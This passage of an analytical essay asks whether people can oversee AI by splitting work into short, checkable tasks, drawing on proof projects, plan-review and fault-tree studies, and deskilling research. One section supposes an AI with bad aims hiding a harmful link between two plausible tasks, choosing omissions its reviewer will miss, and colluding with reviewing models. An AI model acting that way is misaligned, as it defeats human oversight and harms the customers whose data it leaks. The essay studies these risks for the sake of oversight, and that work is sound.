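In late 2023 Terence Tao and three colleagues proved a conjecture about sets that grow unusually little when their members are added together. Tao then organised volunteers, who finished a Lean version of the proof in about three weeks. Early in 2026 the company Math, Inc. used an AI system to complete a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's 2016 solution to the problem of packing spheres in eight dimensions. Mathematicians had already prepared a blueprint for it. In both projects, people who already had a finished proof divided up the work. Like the Polymath project on gaps between primes, they show how well a problem can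 be divided after someone has solved it.

A project Tao started in 2024, by contrast, had no earlier proof to work from. It aimed to determine, for each ordered pair of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, whether the first implies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, questions, and hardly anyone had looked at most of them. Computer searches settled the great majority, and people concentrated on the hard ones that remained. Nobody had to work out how to divide the problem, because it was already a list of separate questions.

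### Open problems that people handed over whole

AI systems have also proved things no person had proved, without anyone dividing the problem for them. In an early case, Tao reported in January 2026 that AI had solved problem 728 on a public list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, more or less by itself after some feedback on a first attempt. People gave the whole problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and a second AI system translated the resulting argument into Lean.

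The AI found whatever smaller steps the proof needed. The people involved needed a statement of the problem and a way to check the answer. This weakens the objection, since a person received a correct solution without the understanding that dividing a problem well supposedly takes. But it gives the proposal little support, because nobody used short tasks. If an oracle can check the whole answer, people don't need to divide the problem to check it. They might still keep tasks short to limit what an AI can do while it works, but a valid proof is no evidence about that.

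Lean also can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Erdős's original wording was ambiguous, and other mathematicians had to reconstruct what he was probably asking. Settling what is being asked takes a few lines and some expert judgment for a theorem, but it is a large part of the work for a question such as whether to build trams.

### Research questions without an answer key

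Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose questions that could not be checked against a known answer. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate computing power for experiments, and web access. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data has drifted away from the kind a model can handle. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6.

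The papers received a 2 and a 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and compiled finished papers, although most of the project's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the agents lacked judgment about the research itself.

The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The agents failed when they had to decide what to do after the first results. The persona agent had planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method gave some encouraging results. The data-drift agent tried six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and spent the remaining 100 or so hours writing a paper to argue that no such signal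 existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents also had something like an oracle. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and in 15 rounds their own reviewing agent never accepted a paper. Its comments included many of the flaws that the human reviewers later named, but it listed the fatal ones among dozens of small ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again. As with the 16 compiler agents and their broken kernel, a verdict on the whole didn't show which decision to change. It's also unclear how accurate the verdicts were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have scored just as well.

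Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way. The team that ran the study says that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team also couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model. A second run of the data-drift question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, though it used up its budget in two days, while the first run left most of its budget unspent.

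The experiment also went beyond the proposal by giving the agents a whole project and leaving every decision to them. Under the proposal, people would choose which ideas to pursue and when to drop one, and agents would do the engineering they proved able to do. Read that way, the result is mildly encouraging, but the people who could have made those choices had spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test whether someone without that experience could have steered the agents to a better paper by handing out one experiment at a time. That experiment would be more useful here.

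### Making an oracle where none exists

In these cases people could check the work against an oracle instead of having to understand it, and in the kernel and the Bun port the oracle also helped show where to divide the work. None of this applies directly to problems without an oracle, which include most problems in strategy and much of research. But supporters of the proposal can reasonably reply that people can build oracles. Carlini wrote tests throughout the project, often after seeing a mistake he hadn't foreseen. Bun's million checks accumulated over years of ordinary work. Writing a test can also take far less insight than passing it, as with the ten-digit check that would have exposed the mistake in Ought's relay. If agents can make thousands of attempts at little cost, it is worth spending months on a good test that nobody would have written for a single human attempt.

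This reply is right about a large class of work. People using AI on a hard engineering problem should probably spend more time on tests than on lists of tasks. Some research questions could also fall into this class of work if researchers first agreed on a measurement.

Checking was harder for the data-drift question. A drift detector can be scored by counting how often it notices a known change. The agent built tests of this kind, mostly with artificial changes it had made itself, and its detectors failed them. The reviewers objected that the tests were too few and too contrived to justify the conclusion. Choosing better tests requires knowing what kinds of drift occur in practice and which of them matter, and the authors had learned much of that by working on the problem. For a compiler, by contrast, people settled what counts as correct long ago and wrote it down.

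A poor check can do more harm than no check, because agents will keep trying to satisfy it for as long as someone pays to run them. The most lenient AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

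## When the AI proposes the division and a person approves it

Even without an oracle, a person can read a plan and judge it. This suggests a way around the standard objection to claim 2. An AI that knows the subject proposes the division, and a person approves it or sends it back, so nobody has to find the division unaided. Many programmers already work this way, since their agents usually draft the specification and the plan.

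The argument for this arrangement is that judging a division is easier than writing one, as it was with the recurrence for the sums that make 100. That recurrence is easy to check partly because every sum either contains the number k or doesn't, so a reader can see that the two groups cover everything without searching for missed sums.

Few plans come with a guarantee like that. The transit comparison covers usefulness, cost and risk, but no argument proves that nothing else matters. A reviewer can find wrong items by checking each one listed, but noticing a missing item may take the knowledge the AI was meant to supply.

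Missing links between tasks are a little easier to look for than missing tasks. Suppose an AI divides a project into 10 tasks and lists six links between them. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each of the other 39 pairs can check them all for missing links in 78 minutes, which is worth doing for a month of work. With 52 tasks there are 1,326 pairs, which would take about 44 hours.

### A car that won't start

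In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) measured how well people notice that something is missing. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches, and engineers use them to estimate risks at nuclear power plants. The study's tree covered the reasons a car might not start, with six main branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

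The three researchers describe the experiment in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They asked three groups of college students to divide every 100 delayed trips among the branches. One group saw the whole tree, another saw it without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief, and the third saw it without the branches for the battery, fuel and other engine problems. They told all three groups that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

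Students who saw the whole tree put 7.8 of every 100 delays under "all other problems" and 39 under the starting system, ignition and mischief. If the students who didn't see those three branches had fully allowed for them, they would have put 46.8 under "all other problems". Instead they put about twice as many there as the first group did, and shared most of the rest among the branches they could see. In effect, they noticed about a fifth of what was missing. A second study gave the same result, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

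The researchers then tested professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average, who were almost as insensitive as the students. This is discouraging for plan review, because the mechanics had the knowledge and any of them could have named a faulty ignition if asked.

But the participants were asked to estimate proportions, not to look for gaps, and a reviewer whose job is to look for them might do better. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook missing branches. People may fail to think of causes they can't see, they may be unsure which causes belong under which heading, or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. If people make that last assumption about an AI, they will trust a tidy, detailed plan more than they should.

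### People reading an AI's plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested something much closer to the proposal. The researchers gave people online six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights, and analysed the results of 248 participants. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out one action at a time. About half the participants could edit the plans, and about half, chosen separately, could approve or correct each action. The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5 and judged three of the agent's six plans faultless.

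Participants who couldn't edit the plans still had to say whether they trusted each one to give the right outcome. On average across the tasks, about 87% of them trusted the flawed plans, about the same share as trusted the faultless ones.

Some of that trust was reasonable. The researchers marked down the plan for the credit card bill, but the agent, working alone, got the right result with it 78% of the time. The plan for changing currency was much worse because it put two transactions into one step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it always left a transaction out. Between 80% and 89% of these participants trusted that plan, although a tutorial had explained the one-action limit. Both transactions appeared in the plan, so a reader who checked only for that would have missed the error.

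Letting people edit the plans didn't help. The three flawed plans scored about 2.7 on average before and after editing, while the three faultless ones fell from 5 to about 4.6. Participants who could edit also reported a heavier mental load and less confidence in the plans. One wrote that planning was hard and that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Checking each action helped more, at least on one task. The plan for a trip to Japan was faultless, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving the plan more carefully wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because it came later. The agent succeeded 3% to 6% of the time when it ran alone and 22% to 23% when people checked each action.

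These participants had little at stake, since they earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. Someone reviewing a plan for their own company would presumably try harder. The agent also ran on an old model, and newer ones write better plans. Still, *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), reports that language models may skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones when they divide a problem. Skipped subtasks are harder for a reviewer to notice because they don't appear in the plan.

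### Divisions that expose a mistake

A good division can also make an omission easier to notice. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took 30 contest problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. An AI system split each faulty program into small functions and described each one's subtask, without changing what the program did. The researchers then asked 11 expert and 19 less skilled programmers to repair the programs.

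The less skilled programmers fully repaired 30% of the undivided programs and 63% of the divided ones. For experts, the figures were 57% and 90%. With a division, the less skilled group did slightly better than unaided experts, and it also worked about three times as fast. Dividing easy problems helped very little.

In two programs, the division exposed the kinds of errors that reviewers of a plan need to find. The first program involved piles of objects. Its division gave separate functions to two special cases, piles of zero and piles of equal size, and programmers who saw the two together quickly realised that a third was missing. The second program was about opening and closing doors. Its division made it obvious that the program treated each door separately, although the doors in the problem affected each other.

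Wen and colleagues' programmers had a great advantage over the mechanics and the people reading GPT-3.5's plans because they knew something was wrong. They had the full problem statement and tests that the program failed, so they kept looking until the tests passed. A person approving a plan doesn't know whether it contains a mistake and has no obvious point at which to stop looking for one.

The AI system had learned what makes a division helpful from records of earlier repairs, which showed how quickly people got each divided program to pass its tests. People who guessed which of two divisions would be more helpful were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5 was right 62.5% of the time after seeing examples from the records, and GPT-4 did better. A person choosing between two plans would therefore probably learn more by trying each on a small part of the work than by reading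 both carefully.

### Splitting an estimate into parts

Strategic plans are the hardest to test. People learn only years later, if ever, whether a company should have entered a market or a government should have signed a treaty, and nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. Many of these problems are also "wicked", so the question may change along the way.

People divide such questions anyway. A handbook chapter from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) advises analysts to break a complex problem into parts and write them down, because most people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Many of the parts are estimates, and researchers can measure how dividing a question affects estimates by asking people about quantities the researchers already know.

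MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people. Some people guessed each quantity directly. Others estimated several parts, which the researchers had chosen, and the product was the answer. The table shows the factor by which a typical estimate was off, so 2 means twice the true figure or half of it.

| Quantity | Direct guess | Guess from parts |
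|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |
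| US presidents so far | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |

MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting helps when a quantity is very large and people are very unsure of it, and that otherwise it often hurts. This was a retreat for Armstrong, who had co-written *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), which found that splitting usually helps and is unlikely to do harm. The new conclusion still slightly overstates the benefit, because only three of the six large quantities (the accidents, the wheat and the area) showed a clear gain. The differences for the other three could be chance.

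The splits failed where the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. People's guesses at each part of the immigration question varied about as much as their guesses at the answer. Errors in the same direction also compound when the parts are multiplied together. Four estimates that are each off by a factor of 2 give a result that is off by a factor of 16 if the errors all point the same way, and typically by a factor of about 4 if they are independent. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* gives the same warning about multiplying parts. A single AI model that estimates all four parts may well err in the same direction on each.

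The people estimating couldn't tell which splits were good. They generally reported less confidence when they worked from parts, and on the wheat question, where the split made them far more accurate, their confidence hardly changed. MacGregor and Armstrong, who were experts on dividing estimates, wrote a split for the immigration question that made the typical error nearly ten times as large, and they found this out only because they could look up the answer.

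### A fare cut

Suppose two ferry companies cross the same strait. Each carries 1,000 passengers a day at $20, and each passenger costs $10 to carry, so each company earns $10,000 a day. One of them asks an AI whether to cut its fare to $17. The AI proposes four tasks:

1. Survey the rival's passengers to find how many would switch at $17.
2. Work out the cost of carrying each extra passenger.
3. Check that the ships and the harbour have room for them.
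4. Check what notice the law requires before a fare changes.

The manager can check every result. The survey shows that 600 passengers would switch, each extra passenger costs $10, the same as the others, and there is plenty of room. The company would then earn 1,600 × $7 = $11,200 a day, or $1,200 more than now, so the recommendation is to make the cut.

The rival then lowers its own fare to $17 and its passengers stay. Each company carries 1,000 people at a profit of $7 each, so the first one earns $7,000 a day, $3,000 less than before. All four results were correct, but the rule that combined them was wrong, because the survey asked what passengers would do if only one fare changed.

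Most managers would spot this omission, since competitors' prices are part of their daily work. Suppose the manager sends the plan back and the AI adds a fifth task, to estimate the chance that the rival matches the fare. The cut pays if this chance is below 1,200 / 4,200, or about 29%. The AI estimates a 90% chance that the rival notices in time to matter, a 40% chance that it then decides to match, and a 70% chance that it can change its fares soon enough. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of a match. The company would then expect to earn about $10,150 a day with the cut, so the revised plan still recommends it.

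But the rival can also keep its passengers by offering them free parking. If there is a 10% chance that it does this instead, the total rises to 35%, the expected profit falls to $9,730 a day, and the company should leave its fare alone. As in the fault tree, a branch is missing, and it is much harder to notice than the first omission. The three parts look complete because they include every step that leads to a matching fare. To find the missing branch, a reviewer has to ask what else the rival could do.

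The fifth task also isn't short and checkable, because a person can't judge the 40% without knowing the rival's managers. A short, checkable task would be "List every fare change on this route in the last ten years, and what the other company did within a month." The answer might show that the rival has matched nine cuts out of ten, which would settle the matter, or that there were no cuts in that time.

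### Looking for what is missing

A reviewer can guard against the fault-tree effect by listing what matters before opening the AI's plan. Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how much both missed, using the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a pond from two catches. Suppose the reviewer lists eight considerations, the AI lists 20, and six are on both lists. The AI found six of the reviewer's eight, or 75%. If it found the same share of everything that matters, there are about 27 considerations in all. The two lists together contain 22, so about five are missing from both.

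The true number is probably higher, because obvious considerations tend to appear on both lists and make the overlap too large. Two copies of the same model would be a particularly bad pair, because they might produce identical lists, and the method would then suggest that nothing was missing.

The person can also write the outline and have the AI divide each part further, which Yang, Guo and colleagues call a hybrid strategy. The manager might start with what the company gains, what the cut costs and how others will respond. An AI would probably add free parking under the last heading by itself. Writing the outline takes less knowledge than writing the full list, and the person understands the largest interfaces because they chose them.

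None of this is much use to a manager who knows nothing about ferries, because their own list would be short and their first division of the problem might be wrong. Approving a plan probably takes less expertise than writing one, but the case of the mechanics gives reason to doubt that even a lot of expertise is enough when the reviewer starts from the finished plan.

### What approval leaves of the safety argument

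The person who approves an AI's plan still sets the goal and can refuse the plan or stop the work between tasks. Each worker still has one short task. But the safety argument also assumed that only a person would arrange the tasks, and now an AI decides what each worker sees, what each check tests and how the results are combined.

An AI with bad aims could spread harm over several tasks that each look reasonable. In a plan for a new booking system, one task might record everything customers type, to help find faults. Another, much later, might send the records to an outside company that repairs faults. Each is common practice and would pass its check, but together they send customers' passwords to strangers. The reviewer has to notice the link without help, because the AI that wrote the plan has no reason to list it.

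The fault-tree result is probably too optimistic for this case. The researchers removed branches without trying to hide the gap, and people still noticed only about a fifth of what was missing. An AI trying to get a plan approved could choose the omission its reviewer was least likely to notice, much as experts defending false claims in Ought's experiments could leave out the evidence against those claims.

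Separating the jobs makes this harder. One model can write the plan, a model from another company can look for harmful combinations, and a third can write the checks. The reviewing model can work through all 1,326 pairs among 52 tasks, which no person would do. Wen and colleagues also found some support for AI review. GPT-4 judged whether its own programs were correct much more accurately after the system had divided them, but it was still right only 43% of the time on one set of problems and 63% on the other. The person then has to trust that the reviewing model is honest, or at least that the models don't share blind spots or cooperate with each other.

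The power to stop the work is useful only if something prompts the person to use it. A plan can do this by stating in advance what should happen and when. The ferry company could approve the fare cut on condition that it ends if the rival responds in any way within two weeks, or if fewer than 300 passengers a day have switched. The manager can then use the ticket sales to check a strategic question that otherwise has no small test. This works only if the manager sets the conditions, because the AI could choose ones that even a bad plan would meet.

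## Whether people who stop doing the subtasks can still divide the work

The ferry manager learned to set sensible conditions for ending a fare cut by spending years setting fares and watching rivals respond. Claim 6 is that people will still have this kind of knowledge after AI has taken over the work they learned it from.

Suppose the planner who compares tram costs looked up the figures herself early in her career and discovered the separate budget for moving water pipes. She has asked about pipes ever since. A younger colleague gives the same task to an AI, receives five figures with page numbers and checks the pages. He never learns about the pipe budget, so he won't include it in his next list of tasks either.

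The worry about claim 6 generalises this case. People learn which parts of a problem affect each other largely by running into the effects. If AI does the subtasks, people run into fewer of them, and the divisions they write get worse. They are also less likely to notice, because noticing takes the same knowledge, just as the younger colleague doesn't know the one fact that would make him suspicious of his figures.

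The planner could forget what she knows, or it could become outdated as cities change how they budget, but her colleague never learned it in the first place. An organisation can therefore do well for years on what its older staff learned before AI, and find out how little the younger staff know only when the older ones retire.

### Watching a machine do the work

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She discussed industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a person watches it, ready to take over if something goes wrong.

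An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years only watching may handle the controls like a beginner. They then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsiness. They also have to take over just when something is wrong with the plant, which takes more skill than usual.

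Bainbridge thought operators learn how a process behaves only by using their knowledge and seeing whether it works. She believed people taught in a classroom without practice wouldn't understand or remember much. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators couldn't be expected to have.

She also doubted that operators could check the computer. Companies install it because it makes better decisions than people do, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. A person who approves an AI's plan in an unfamiliar field is in much the same position.

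Part of her argument depends on operators having only seconds or minutes to act, and she ended by saying that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Someone dividing a research project has days. But extra time doesn't help people who never learned what to look for, so her argument about them applies fully to the proposal.

### Fiat stops designing its parts

The closest evidence on dividing work comes from *Beyond product architecture* (Becker and Zirpoli, 2011), which drew on 77 interviews at the Italian carmaker Fiat, its research centres and its suppliers between 1997 and 2008.

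In the 1990s, Fiat handed suppliers the design of brakes, suspensions, dashboards, air conditioning and safety systems. At the peak, suppliers did 85% of the engineering design, measured by the car's value. Fiat still designed the overall architecture and made the systems work together, much as people would under the proposal.

Engineers had usually designed the fuel and air intake, the engine and the exhaust one after another, and a supplier could develop the catalytic converter largely on its own. Carmakers then added oxygen sensors and software that adjusted the fuel based on their readings, which made these parts closely interdependent. The old division of work no longer suited the car, and Fiat's engineers had little chance to learn how the parts now interacted because suppliers were doing the design work.

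Most of the cars performed well by the time they went on sale, but they cost too much and arrived late. Fiat's engineers gave suppliers vague and incomplete specifications, which led to expensive redesigns and negotiations over who would pay for them. Fiat's director of vehicle concept and integration said, "you cannot integrate the performance of components you know very little about". MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?* describes a very similar case at a European carmaker it calls Alpha, and distinguishes between making systems fit together physically and making them perform well together. For example, a seat and a suspension can both fit a car and still give a rough ride.

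Engineers in Fiat's research centres still understood the components in depth, but those on the development projects, who dealt with suppliers every day, had only a vague idea of how to design them. This suggests that, under the proposal, the person who writes the subtasks has to understand them, even if others in the organisation already do.

This is one company's experience, and the diagnosis comes partly from managers looking back on a strategy they had abandoned. Becker and Zirpoli acknowledge that Fiat's problems had complex causes. Without a comparison to a similar carmaker that kept its design work through the same change, it's hard to tell how much of the trouble came from lost knowledge and how much from electronics being new to everyone.

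### Knowing more than the firm makes

Other firms have bought parts without losing their understanding of them. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied aircraft engine control systems in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* and argued that firms need to know more than their own production requires. The technologies in a product improve at different speeds, so a part that once suited the parts around it may now limit their performance. Parts also affect each other in ways nobody predicted. Prencipe (2000) had found that engine makers need to understand how bought components work inside in order to specify, test and integrate them.

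Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, argues that electronic controls were already arriving during the period that Brusoni and his co-authors classed as hydromechanical. That makes it harder to credit the digital change with reorganising the industry, but it doesn't contradict their point about what firms need to know.

Fujitsu's experience with disc drives shows how this extra knowledge can help. *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) cites earlier research on the company. While drives consisted of fairly independent parts, Fujitsu relied on outside suppliers as heavily as its competitors did, but unlike them it kept investing in its laboratories' knowledge of materials, components and whole drives. When a new kind of reading head made the parts depend on each other again, Fujitsu adapted best.

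Fujitsu's case seems to show that a firm can understand parts it doesn't make, whereas Becker and Zirpoli concluded that, at least in circumstances like Fiat's, learning requires doing. These findings are compatible if Fujitsu's researchers were still working on components in the laboratory. A person who hands subtasks to AI might likewise stay competent by doing similar work elsewhere.

### Marshall's dirty hands

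NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which developed the Saturn rockets, did some of the work itself partly for this reason. Its engineers had come from the Army, where they designed and built the first 17 Redstone missiles before training Chrysler's staff to take over, according to *The Center in the Saturn Years*, a chapter of NASA's history of the centre. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* records that Marshall also assembled the bottom stages of the first three Saturn V rockets to fly, and developed the unit that held the rocket's guidance equipment before IBM produced it.

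By 1962 the Saturn programme had outgrown Marshall's workshops, and most of the work had to go to contractors. The centre's director, Wernher von Braun, told his technical staff to keep their "hands dirty" with in-house projects chosen to keep their knowledge up to date. *Managing Saturn* reports that he thought this was the best preparation for judging contractors' proposals. The projects also let new graduates, who knew more theory than practice, acquire the skill.

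Marshall's engineers could write very detailed requirements into contracts, and they knew what things cost to make. Karl Heimburg, who ran the test laboratory, recalled that companies would quote three times what a job should cost, and Marshall would threaten to do the work itself.

Marshall also stood out for how closely it inspected its contractors' work. When it took over the contract for the Centaur rocket, it assigned 140 people where the Air Force had used eight. In the Saturn years, it had up to a tenth of its staff in offices at contractors' plants. This inspection may explain as much of Marshall's success as building things itself did. Much of the praise for Marshall also comes from people who worked there. Another company coordinated the Atlas missile for the Air Force without making any of the parts.

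### Trials of AI and skill

Two studies measured how using AI affects people's skills. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers still learn when they use an AI assistant. They recruited 52 people, mostly junior software engineers, who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had to write code with Trio, and the researchers randomly chose who could use the assistant.

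Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The assistant group had finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think helped them learn. This supports the first step of the worry about claim 6.

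Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations averaged 65% or more. But each group was small and people chose their own approach, so the more capable programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations. One short session also can't show what people would learn over a year.

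The other study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), is about losing a skill. It compared bowel examinations that experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish clinics, in the three months before and the three months after the clinics began using AI to point out growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

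The drop of six percentage points has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study did not randomly assign the doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive without the AI and might recover quickly.

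These two studies measure how well people do or understand a task, not how well they divide one. Nobody asked the programmers to split a project into tasks for someone else, and looking for growths doesn't involve dividing work. Anthropic's records of coding sessions are slightly more relevant, since people who knew their subject handed over larger pieces of work than novices did. But the records don't show whether people lose that knowledge after months of handing work over.

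### Architects who never laid a brick

Many people divide work they can't do. Architects design brick buildings without having laid bricks, and most programmers no longer write assembly language, a readable form of the machine's instructions. Few people think this makes their buildings or programs worse.

In both cases, though, the work people don't do themselves is unusually predictable. An architect can look up what they need to know about brickwork, such as how thick a wall of a certain height must be, in published tables. A compiler translates every program by the same rules and rarely makes a mistake, so programmers seldom need to know about the machine code it produces. They also still write code in a higher-level language, so they deal every day with how the parts of their programs interact. Someone who has AI agents write all the code may stop dealing with those interactions too.

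A boundary between subtasks can also stop being reliable. Fiat could safely leave the catalytic converter to a supplier until software linked it to the engine. Someone has to understand the work on the other side of the boundary. Chris Lattner could judge the C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote because he had spent years building compilers. If AI writes the next generation of compilers, fewer people will learn enough to give that kind of review.

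Supporters of the proposal can also argue that dividing work is a separate skill, which people learn by practising it. Someone directing AI workers might divide 50 projects in the time two used to take, and see how each turned out. This could teach them more about dividing work than years of doing subtasks.

Whether people who stop doing the subtasks can still divide the work depends on whether they find out why a division failed. Players in Ought's experiments practised a great deal without learning to divide well, and the people who compared divided programs for Wen and colleagues couldn't tell which would be more helpful. In the billing system described earlier, two workers had defined a month differently. If an agent repairs the code and reports only that all tests now pass, the person who wrote the tasks learns nothing, but if it reports that the two definitions clashed, they learn nearly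 what a programmer would have learned by fixing it. People could therefore require every worker to report where its work clashed with another's, which takes little effort and gives them some of the experience they lose by not doing the subtasks.

### Keeping some of the work

The most obvious remedy is for people to keep doing some of the subtasks. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. Operators at one plant evidently wanted this, since they switched the process to manual on night shifts when no managers were present.

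It matters which subtasks people keep doing. Suppose a project has 52 tasks and a person does five, picked at random. For any two linked tasks, there is an 18% chance that the person does at least one and less than a 1% chance that they do both. Doing five neighbouring tasks that affect each other would teach the person much more about how tasks are linked, for the same amount of work.

Fiat went further and kept whole projects. It no longer had the time or money to take back all its design work, but it hired some engineers and cut the share it outsourced to about half. It then chose one new car in each market segment as a *template*. Its own engineers designed that car's key systems and made them work together, with help from suppliers. Outside firms could then develop the segment's other cars from the template's solutions. Development time for some cars fell from 26 months to 18 or even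 15, though better simulation software also contributed.

How often people need to do a whole project depends on how quickly the links change. Suppose a type of project has 20 links, a person learns them all by doing one project, and some are replaced each year. The table shows how many of the current links the person knows, averaged over the years from one project to the next.

| Person does a whole project | 5% of links change each year | 20% of links change each year |
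|---|---|---|
| Every year | 20 | 20 |
| Every 2 years | 19.5 | 18 |
| Every 4 years | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Every 10 years | 16.1 | 8.9 |

This leaves out forgetting, which would make long gaps worse, and anything the person learns from reading about other people's projects. But it suggests an occasional project is enough in a settled field and far from enough in one like car electronics in the 1990s. If AI speeds up a field, its links will probably change faster, and people will have to do whole projects more often.

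Practice problems are another option. Bainbridge recommended simulators, though she pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. Similarly, a research group could have newcomers divide a problem it has already solved, then compare their divisions with the links the group found during the real work. This would give them feedback that a live project may take months to provide.

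Reading good summaries from the AI is probably a weaker remedy. Bainbridge wondered whether operators would learn less about a plant from a display so clear that they didn't have to think about it. A polished summary of a worker's results could have the same effect. People might learn more from the summary if they first had to predict the result.

All these remedies take time now and bring benefits only later, so a company under pressure will be tempted to cut them. Fiat recognised its problem only when it could no longer afford the obvious solution. A company that uses AI may also get less warning, because its checks can all pass while the people who write them know less each year.

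### Measuring the loss directly

Researchers could test claim 6 by following engineers, some experienced and some new to the field, for a year. They would have all the engineers divide the same problem at the start, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. The first group would do the subtasks themselves. The second would divide projects and check the results while AI did every subtask. The third would work like the second but carry out one whole project in four by hand.

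At the end of the year, each participant would divide a new problem without help. The researchers would give each division to the same AI workers, with the same budget, and score the finished product against a test the participants hadn't seen. Because the workers would be identical, differences between the groups would come from the divisions. The researchers could also run each division many times, which would be far too expensive with human workers.

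The researchers would test whether people can see that they have got worse by asking them beforehand which tasks were likely to clash and how confident they were. A person whose divisions fail more often but whose confidence hasn't dropped has also lost the ability to notice the decline. A second problem, in which some familiar links no longer hold, would distinguish people who had kept up with the field from those relying on an old division.

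If 60% of the first group's divisions and 40% of the second group's led to a working product, the researchers would need about 95 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, or fewer if each person divided several problems. They would also have to compare the groups separately for beginners and for experienced engineers, because a year may be too short for an expert to lose much skill but long enough for a beginner to miss learning the trade.
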